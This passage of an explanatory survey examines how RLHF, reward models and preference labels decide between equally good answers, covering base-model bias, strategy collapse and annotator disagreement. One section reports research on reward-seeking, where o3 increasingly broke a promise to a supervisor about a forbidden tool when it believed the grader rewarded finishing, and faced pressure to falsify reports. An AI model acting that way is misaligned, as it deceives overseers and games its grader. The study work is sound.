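Those ten models differed in other ways too, so the team trained its own reward models. It started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same labels and training settings for both, including the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In one pair of runs, each model trained for two passes over Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. The team saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 steps, out of roughly 9,600.

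The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies as both models moved towards the middle, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before it had closed. The labels clearly had an effect. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy".

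To see how much data it would take to weaken the bias, the team also trained reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different collection. More data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That amount wasn't always enough. In a further experiment with Alibaba's Qwen as the base, the gap between Qwen and each of the other two hadn't closed after 100,000 comparisons. A striking gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000. Those researchers' method had an extra term to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues think this term may have preserved the biases too.

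The bias was there before any training on preference labels. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to the words, and so did the earlier versions trained only on general text. The team then turned the RLHF formula around to ask what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. From the formula, that reward is proportional to

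log( π_Llama(y) / π_Gemma(y) ),

plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The team weighted this by how likely the models were to give each answer, so that words neither would ever use didn't dominate the result. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

A base model's bias can enter RLHF twice, through the reference model and through the reward model's scores. Suppose a language model starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of an answer about freedom over an equally good one about love. A reward model built on the same base inherits the bias and scores the freedom answer 0.1 points higher. At β = 0.1, the ideal trained model has odds of 2 × exp(0.1/0.1), or about 5.4 to 1, even if no judge compared the two answers. A larger β would reduce the effect of the scores but leave the reference model's bias in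 place.

One-word answers are a narrow test, but Christian and colleagues note that earlier work found similar patterns in longer responses. They saw the difference in existing reward models with up to 27 billion parameters, though the models they trained themselves were much smaller. There's no sign that Meta wanted the preference for freedom or that Google wanted the preference for love. A developer who picks a base model for its price or benchmark scores takes on its bias without having compared the two preferences.

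### Staying close to the starting model

The starting model can also determine which of several equally correct answers the trained model gives when a program checks the answers instead of a reward model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) showed a small neural network handwritten digits and accepted any even answer for an even digit and any odd answer for an odd one. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were equally correct.

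The network had already learned some of this task, along with a separate task of recognising clothes. The team then trained it further on the digits alone, in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the team rewarded the network when its answer was even or odd as required. In supervised training, the team chose an arbitrary mixture of correct answers and taught the network to copy it. Both methods could reach high accuracy, but reinforcement learning changed the network's output probabilities much less and did less damage to its ability to recognise clothes.

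The distance from the starting network, measured as KL divergence on the digit task, predicted this damage. A single curve explained about 96 per cent of the variation across training methods, and it also fitted a second arbitrary mixture of correct answers. The team then worked out which fully accurate mixture was closest to the starting network and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from the solution it found, and supervised training could find a better one when given the right examples.

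Shenfeld and colleagues explain the effect with a simple result. If you sample answers from a model and discard the wrong ones, the distribution of the remaining answers is the closest to the original, in KL divergence, of all distributions that are always correct. For example, if a model gives correct answer A 50 per cent of the time, correct answer B 30 per cent of the time and a wrong answer otherwise, then A makes up 62.5 per cent of the remaining answers and B 37.5 per cent, which preserves their original ratio of 5 to 3. They also prove that, under certain conditions, repeated training of this kind converges to the closest perfect solution that the model can represent.

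That seems to contradict the equation from Sinha and colleagues, in which the more common of two correct answers becomes steadily more likely relative to the other. The proof treats training as a sequence of exact steps, each of which reweights the model's answers and then finds the closest distribution the model can produce. Ordinary gradient steps don't have to follow that path. In Sinha's version of the same example, the odds in favour of the more common answer have grown from 5:3 to 3:1 by the time the error rate has fallen to 2 per cent.

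But both models are still close to where they started. With 2 per cent errors, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.15 for the model that keeps the odds at 5 to 3 and 0.19 for the one that has drifted to 3 to 1, compared with 1.11 for a model trained to give only answer B. So reinforcement learning can favour nearby solutions even when a tie drifts towards the more common answer.

The same team found less forgetting under reinforcement learning in a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on maths, chemistry and tool use, and in a robot model trained to pick up a can. These runs used no KL penalty. For the language model, distance from the starting model was a weaker but still useful predictor, explaining about 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The team compared four algorithms on the chemistry task. The two that trained on the model's own current answers kept the model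 closer to its starting point than the two that used a fixed set of answers. Whether the algorithm also learned from wrong answers made little difference.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In most cases, models trained with GRPO improved and forgot by similar amounts with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one. The exception was Llama on an instruction-following task. Supervised training caused less forgetting when the researchers generated new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. Generating answers only once, before training, wasn't enough.

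Both teams measured forgetting, which is only indirect evidence of how training settles ties between equally good answers. A model could keep all its general knowledge and still come to write every answer about sleep in bullets. The experiments also show how much the outcome of a tie depends on where the training answers come from. In some of the supervised runs by Chen and colleagues, a much larger Llama model wrote the answers for the smaller models to copy. If that model had tended to use bullets, the smaller ones would have learned to use them too, whatever format they tended to use before training.

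### Accuracy that outlasts variety

A model that stays close to its start on average can still lose some of its ways of solving a problem, and its accuracy may not show this for a while. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied such losses in training with automatically checked rewards. They wanted to group a model's attempts by method, without relying on people to say which attempts were alike. For two attempts i and j at the same problem, they calculate

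K_ij = U_i · U_j,

where U_i is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make attempt i more likely. When K_ij is positive, reinforcing one attempt also makes the other more likely. Two attempts belong to the same "strategy" if this is so and if they also respond in nearly the same way to the reinforcement of every other attempt. On a set of maths problems, the resulting groups corresponded to solution methods that another language model had identified by reading the attempts.

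Huang and colleagues prove that GRPO and two related algorithms tend to concentrate nearly all the probability for a given problem on one strategy while the model is still reasonably accurate. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of strategies to stay that accurate across varied problems. Accuracy should therefore drop suddenly at some point, and in their experiments several standard methods improved for a while and then collapsed.

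Before the fall, accuracy gives little warning. The team therefore proposed a different measure,

MEI = ‖ Σ v_i ‖² / Σ ‖ v_i ‖²,

in which v_i is the direction of change that attempt i calls for in the model's raw output scores. If 16 attempts call for unrelated changes, MEI is about 1, and if they all call for the same change it is 16. In one GRPO run, MEI crossed the team's warning level early on, well before accuracy collapsed. A developer watching only accuracy would have seen a successful run. The warning level was 1.013, barely above the value for unrelated attempts, so MEI on its own would be thin evidence that the model had lost methods. The team also checked the strategies more directly and found that distinct ones were disappearing.

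The paper argues that a fixed KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Its proof assumes that the best strategy earns more reward than the second best, by a large enough margin relative to β. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a penalty preserves the odds between exactly tied answers. But two methods of solving a problem will rarely be exactly tied. If one works 80 per cent of the time and the other 75, their average rewards differ by 0.05, and under a weak penalty that gap is enough to make the second method disappear.

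Huang and colleagues had another language model suggest four approaches to each training problem, so that the model being trained would keep using several methods. It practised all four, and a penalty discouraged any of them from growing much faster than the rest. On the 2026 AIME, a US mathematics competition with 30 problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose to 56.7 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent for the best standard methods, a difference of about four problems. With 128 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once was 32.6 percentage points higher. Without the penalty, the suggestions brought little or no improvement.

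Results differed on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Each question has only four options, which breaks a condition of the second proof, so a model can narrow to one strategy without its accuracy necessarily collapsing. Anyone relying on the score might therefore miss a loss of variety.

### Equally rewarded motives

Models can also produce the same answers for different reasons. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), and involves an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still play competently, but it had learned to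 run to the right instead of to get the coin.

One remedy is to add levels in which the coin isn't at the end, so that the two goals earn different rewards. This remedy may fail for reward-seeking, a motive that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that tries to do what users want. Adding more training examples doesn't separate the two if the reward-seeking model correctly works out what the grader rewards in those too.

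The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs and watched what happened to its behaviour. They first used choices that make no difference to whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the two copies use double quotes, the measure is

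Δ = log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) ).

A positive Δ means the model follows the grader more than the leadership. The team could have stated the preferences in a prompt, but the model might have disbelieved them or recognised that it was being tested.

The documents need to describe two parties with opposite preferences because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents saying that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must want to comply and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aims only to please users could adopt double quotes by inferring that the grader reflects what users like.

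Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this mainly to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, the change in Δ over training is a safer guide than a single value.

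They then applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while how it sided in conflicts between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but results were mixed on two of the other tests.

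In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its work without breaking that promise. One set of documents taught the model that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set taught the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
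|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs is about 0.7 on the log-odds scale at the early stage and 4.2 at the late one. Before it read any documents, the late model already broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

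The late model had much more training than the early one, so their scores aren't matched. Different motives, however, earn the same reward on any task where the grader and the developer agree. To study why one motive might still gain on another, Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, which presents a simpler mathematical model, arrives at the same hypothesis.

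Two habits may score equally well on a single task, but the one that works on more kinds of task can be reinforced more often. Suppose training includes 1,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A habit that works for only one kind can be reinforced at most 100 times, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced all 1,000 times. With 100 kinds of task, the narrow habit's maximum falls to 10.

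But trying to help the user is also a general habit, so variety alone doesn't explain why reward-seeking would beat it. For that to happen, the grader must sometimes reward something the user doesn't want, or the starting model must already lean towards reward-seeking. The starting point matters in both of the simple models that researchers have proposed. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" training, in which behaviour that is common at the start gains the most. In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if training is varied enough. Each time its initial probability is halved, the variety needed for it to win is multiplied by about the same factor. We don't yet know how well the numbers from these toy models carry over to a large training run.

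A developer can produce a similar ambiguity by training a model on the test it uses to check that model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that training Claude on cases like those in an alignment test raised its score on that test but didn't improve the results of separate audits. A high score on the test could mean that the model has become more trustworthy in general, or that it has learned how to behave in that kind of case. Like D'Amour's stress tests, the audits checked behaviour that the score left open.

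### What the labels leave unexplained

In many of these experiments, a program checked whether a digit was even, a maths answer was correct or the agent had reached the coin, and no judge compared answers. The lost strategies and the agent's run to the right therefore show the effects of starting models, seeds and the choice of training tasks, not of a judge's preferences.

In the reward-model experiments, every model in a comparison was trained on the same preference labels, so Christian and colleagues can trace the remaining gap between Llama and Gemma to the starting models. The labels themselves moved the two reward models closer together, with one scoring "choice" higher than before and the other scoring "families" higher. We can't tell from that movement whether the judges chose out of value, habit or convenience, because all three would have produced the same labels. Training more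 models on those labels wouldn't separate the three explanations.

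## What preference datasets reward when quality is matched

A preference label records which response a judge chose but not why. With thousands of labels, researchers can look for the reasons statistically. They take pairs of responses to the same prompt that are equal on some measure of quality, and check whether anything else predicts which response wins. If the judges picked at random, nothing would. But if only one response in each pair has bullets, and it wins 60 of every 100 pairs, the judges are responding to bullets or to something that tends to come with them.

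The method is only as reliable as its measure of quality, because two responses with the same rating may still differ in merit in ways the rating doesn't capture.

### Familiar wording in HelpSteer

*Verbalized Sampling* used this method to test for typicality bias, which its derivation of mode collapse assumes. The data came from HelpSteer, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe as 10,000 prompts with four responses each. One annotator rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then asked which response in each pair had the higher rating for helpfulness, and fitted

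P(i has the higher helpfulness rating) = σ( α · (ℓ_i − ℓ_j) ),

where ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token under a base model. If familiarity makes no difference, α should be about zero. It came out at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07.

When two responses differ in familiarity by one standard deviation, these weights give the more typical one odds of 1.42 or 1.47 to 1, so it wins 59 or 60 pairs in 100. The researchers also ran the test on all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness, and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The weights fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

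The researchers inferred each preference in this test from two separate ratings, not from an annotator's direct comparison of the responses. Wang and colleagues suspect that people who rate responses one at a time apply different expectations from people who compare them. In their early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences converted from ratings performed comparatively poorly.

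*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a simpler check on four other datasets. Five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. But the researchers didn't match these pairs on quality, so the preferred responses may have been more probable simply because they were better. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 had also supplied the labels.

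### When familiar text is also clearer

The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the matched pairs. Two answers can be equally correct even if one is written more plainly, and readers have good reason to prefer the plainer one. Plain sentences are also usually easier to predict, so a positive α could come from a preference for familiarity, clarity, or both.

HelpSteer also has ratings for coherence and verbosity, so a researcher could match pairs on those too. If α then fell close to zero, most of the bias would be a preference for well-written answers. If α stayed high, familiarity would be a more likely explanation. Even then, the result would depend on what the coherence ratings measure, since a rater may find a text coherent partly because it is familiar.

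The correctness scale is also coarse. Two answers can both get a 3 even if one contains a slightly worse mistake. If typical text tends to have fewer mistakes, α will partly reflect the remaining difference in correctness.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, discuss how predictability relates to quality. A story with its words in random order is very unpredictable and very bad. But human writing isn't the most predictable text, and earlier research found that the quality of generated text falls when it is too predictable or too unpredictable. A single weight can't represent a relationship that rises and then falls. If HelpSteer contains many slightly broken responses, α may mostly reflect the judges' dislike of those, and we would learn little from it about how they choose between a good conventional answer and a good unusual one.

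Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that very short texts score as unusual, because the first tokens of a text are hard to predict with little context. When they scored stories without the writing prompt, the one-word story "Silence" came out as extremely surprising. They fixed this by putting the prompt before the story. *Verbalized Sampling* also conditions on the prompt, but its regressions didn't control for length. Later tokens are usually easier to predict than early ones, so some of the apparent preference for typical text could be a preference for longer answers.

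In their main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Fine-tuning on example answers made the stories more predictable to the other family's base model, by 9 per cent per token for OLMo-2 and 25 per cent for Zephyr. Later training on preference labels didn't increase this further, but it did make the stories more predictable to the family's own trained model, so it may have strengthened a style specific to each family.

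When the models judged which story was better, with length held fixed, the best estimates showed that no trained model's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point over its base model's. The experiment had only ten prompts, so growth of up to about 5 points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. This doesn't contradict the HelpSteer result, which concerns people and general requests, but it suggests that a model can come to write more predictably without preferring predictable writing much more than before. At least some of the narrowing happened before anyone's preferences were used in training.

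### Searching for features without a hypothesis

The HelpSteer researchers had to think of typicality before they could test it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) wanted a method that could find features nobody had thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, they convert each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit makes each feature more likely to represent a single recognisable contrast.

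Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if its labels agree with the feature better than chance. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count fixed.

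The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness could otherwise dominate the labels. They didn't match the remaining responses on a quality rating, so the responses could still differ in quality, and unsurprisingly, direct and relevant ones did well.

They applied the method to seven datasets. The features predicted labels fairly well, achieving about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance. Responses with structured formatting won consistently. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to cover a range of values, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points.

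Most other preferences were specific to a dataset, and some reversed between datasets:

| Feature | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | LMArena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing unsafe requests | HH-RLHF | LMArena |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRISM contains conversations about values and contested topics. These reversals could occur even if the judges had the same values, since a joke may suit a Reddit thread but spoil a conversation about abortion. But developers often mix such datasets, and the setting may then be part of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

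The responses annotators choose from also limit what a dataset can show, as they did when nearly all the sleep answers had bullets. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model would answer at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content.

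Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also check how much individuals differed. Annotators differed most, by a wide margin, on whether they preferred paragraphs or lists. Lists win easily overall, but the researchers estimate that 18 per cent of annotators prefer paragraphs. Their predictions improved slightly when they adjusted only this feature for each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations.

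On LMArena the strongest feature was refusal, which lowered the win rate by 31 points. In many of these pairs, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had complied. The researchers took up to 1,000 pairs in which refusal was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where random guessing would give 25. Its performance on other tests, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error. Many people would agree with the researchers' judgment of what a safe model should do, but the swap used that judgment to override the preferences users had recorded.

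Movva and colleagues warn that a feature can predict labels without causing them. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The annotators may have disliked irrelevance, since in the examples the model had brought up sustainability when the question had nothing to do with it. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, because 75 per cent of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn from these labels to mark down sustainability in answers where it matters.

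### Changing one feature at a time

An experimenter can separate such causes by editing a response so that only one feature changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs and could call a tie.

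Some of these pairs are more evenly matched than others. For a question about exercise, the structured version puts the same three benefits into a numbered list. The jargon version replaces healthy blood pressure with "hemodynamic homeostasis", which most readers would find less useful, and the vague version drops details. Lists are therefore the best test of how judges choose between equally good answers, while the other features mostly test whether a model can detect that an answer is worse.

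The team tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork dataset. On average across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4 per cent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the figure was above 50 per cent. The models preferred the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, about as often as people did. Language models used directly as judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

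To see where the reward models' preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one response had a list, that response was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. Across the edited pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with the exaggerated feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

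Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. Part of this amplification comes from how they count preferences. Suppose a reward model learns the 54.4 per cent lean towards jargon exactly, which gives jargon an advantage of about 0.18 points. If two responses differ only in jargon, the one with jargon always scores higher. Because the count ignores the size of the difference, the model appears to prefer jargon in 100 per cent of pairs. The counting method can't explain everything, though, because people who saw the edited pairs favoured jargon much less than the models did. In the original data, jargon may often have come with expertise or detail that made the answer better.

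To correct the models, the team looked for training pairs in which neither response had a given feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, and the team added the new pair to the training data, with the original chosen response still marked as better. They also included ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). After the models trained further on this data, their average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

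It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The reward models had already favoured lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less, so the correction went too far. It trained them to penalise any feature the researchers had classed as a bias, including one that people wanted.

### Pairs on which judges disagree

A majority vote, as in that experiment, doesn't show how many people disagreed. For *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the researchers obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets. MultiPref has four annotators for each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, has three to five. The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or called it a tie. By this definition, 39 per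 cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were contested.

They read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | Responses follow different valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
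| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Error | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 contested pairs from each dataset and tested them on 50 more, and they agreed only moderately about which causes applied. But in both datasets, length is the most common cause of disagreement and errors account for a minority of cases, so further fact-checking would leave many of the disagreements unresolved.

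Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the majority's choice in each pair. The models were about as confident when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. For MultiPref, the average probability that a model gave to the response it scored higher was 0.79 when no annotator had opposed the majority, 0.80 when the pair was contested, and 0.82 when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. For HelpSteer2, the average was 0.75 for agreed pairs and 0.72 for contested ones.

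Pairs that most annotators had called ties got lower values, but not the 0.5 that a tie implies. They averaged 0.66 on MultiPref. That probability corresponds to a score gap of about 0.68 points, and at β = 0.1 the ideal trained model would multiply the odds between two such responses by more than 800. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's choice brought the average much closer to a tie, at 0.58, but the remaining gap of about 0.32 points would still multiply the odds by about 25.

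Training on every label still didn't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, the average was 0.66 for contested pairs and 0.67 for agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range can indicate that people disagree about it.

Some pairs may give a reward model very little to learn from. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF and a small reward model trained on them. In 26 per cent of pairs, the trained model still scored the response that people had rejected higher. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73 per cent of pairs, these marks gave no reason to prefer either text, and when the researchers read examples themselves, they often couldn't tell the two apart either.

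When GPT-4 Turbo did prefer one text, its choice tended to match the reward model's, even when the human label differed. It agreed with the human label in 86 per cent of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but in only 34 per cent of those it had ranked wrongly both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous entries partly explain the mismatch. Some labels may be little more than guesses, so a reward model that ranks those pairs differently isn't necessarily wrong. But the two models might also make the same mistakes, since both learned from large amounts of general text.

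A yes-or-no mark is also a crude measure, because two helpful answers can differ a lot in how helpful they are. Suppose the labels were random in the 73 per cent of pairs that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't separate. A reward model could then match at most about 64 per cent of all labels, by getting the other 27 per cent right and half of the random ones. The reward model in this study matched 74 per cent. It may have memorised some labels, since the researchers tested it on data that it had trained on. If memorisation doesn't explain the result, people's choices in those pairs followed something that the marks for helpfulness and harmlessness had missed. One possibility is eloquence, which raised a text's score by 0.81 points when the other marked features were held equal. But an earlier version of the model, trained only on other datasets, already scored eloquent texts 1.40 points higher.

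### The reasons annotators gave

The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference seem to have paid little attention to style. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators compare the two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and explain their choice in writing. The guidelines put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. If two responses were otherwise equal, annotators were to prefer the shorter one. Some still wrote in their explanations that the responses were equal.

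A language model then checked one explanation for each of 6,618 pairs against a list of possible reasons. Of these explanations, 5.9 per cent mentioned stylistic factors and 1.4 per cent mentioned sycophantic ones, such as agreement with the user's beliefs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. The guidance may well have helped, but they had no comparison group without it.

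The style category is also narrow. It covers whether a response is friendly, polite, funny, engaging or persuasive, among other things, but formatting and length come under other headings. The language model found that 13.5 per cent of explanations mentioned structure, 19.7 per cent mentioned concision and 38 per cent mentioned good writing. An annotator who chose an answer for its bullet points would therefore probably not be counted in the 5.9 per cent.

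The researchers had also removed 10 per cent of the pairs because annotators' judgments were too far apart and another 22 per cent because the average preference was close to zero. This filtering makes sense for training a reward model, but Zhang and colleagues found that length and format were leading causes of disagreement in the HelpSteer2 ratings. The explanations from the remaining pairs therefore probably understate how often style decides a choice.

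When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. The forced comparison may have revealed small differences in quality that the five-point scale had missed. But annotators would also have agreed with one another if they had applied the rule about shorter answers or shared the same habits, so their consistency doesn't show which explanation is correct.

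Stated reasons and fitted predictors can also differ when annotators are honest and understand their own reasons. In the HelpSteer test, the more typical response won about 59 pairs in 100 when the two were one standard deviation apart. It would have won 50 without the bias, so familiarity changed the result in about 9. Even if every affected annotator had noticed and reported this, only about 9 explanations in 100 would mention familiarity. A weak influence on many choices can therefore be easy to detect in a regression even though few people mention it, and reward models learn from the overall pattern.

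People don't always know why they chose something, and in experiments they have invented reasons for choices they never made. Guidelines also influence the reasons annotators give, because they define what counts as a good one. Someone who has read that correctness matters most is unlikely to write "this one looked more like what I'm used to". Written explanations still provide some information. Movva and colleagues compared their features with reasons written by Community Alignment annotators, which their method had not used. In 60.4 per cent of cases, the reason matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

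### Why a correlation can't identify a value

Suppose a regression shows that answers with lists win 65 per cent of otherwise equal pairs. The judges may have valued the lists, chosen them out of habit or found them convenient, and the labels alone can't show which. Edited pairs, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, can show that the list itself causes the preference, but not whether the judges would endorse that preference.

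Some influences on a label aren't in the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing language models, notes that users may take a faster response to be more fluent or reliable. If the faster models also write in lists, the labels will favour lists even though the users were reacting to speed. The paper also says that the effects of answer style are hard to separate from genuine preference.

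Comparing datasets helps show how general a preference is. The preference for jokes reverses between Reddit and HH-RLHF, so it isn't general. A preference for structured answers appears across many datasets, which makes it harder to attribute to one site or one set of instructions. It could still be a widespread habit, especially if most of the judges have used similar chatbots. Records that identify annotators help show who holds a preference. Community Alignment's records suggest that 18 per cent of its annotators prefer paragraphs, but they don't show whether these annotators, or those who prefer structured answers, would change their minds after a month of reading the other format.

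## How much written instructions and labelling procedures leave open

If a developer tells labellers to prefer truthful answers and they do, the instruction explains their labels. Their tastes and habits have more influence where the instructions conflict or don't apply. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out to measure how often that happens. They borrow the word "discretion" from law, where it means a judge's freedom to decide when the rules don't settle a case. Higher courts can review such decisions, but preference labels don't include reasons that anyone could review.

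### An audit with 21 principles

The team took 21 one-sentence principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that drew up rules for a chatbot with public input. The principles include being helpful, obeying the user, avoiding harm, protecting free speech and not posing as a source of professional advice. The team applied them to two public safety datasets: the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators also recorded which response was more helpful and which was safer.

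For each pair of responses, the researchers asked GPT-4o a separate question about every principle: which response follows it better, or does neither? They asked in both orders and discarded the few cases where the order changed the answer. They call GPT-4o the "oracle", because their measures treat its verdicts as correct. With 21 verdicts per pair, they could sort the pairs into three groups:

- **Consensus:** one response does better on at least one principle, and the other does better on none.
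- **Conflict:** each response does better on at least one principle.
- **Indifference:** neither response does better on any principle.

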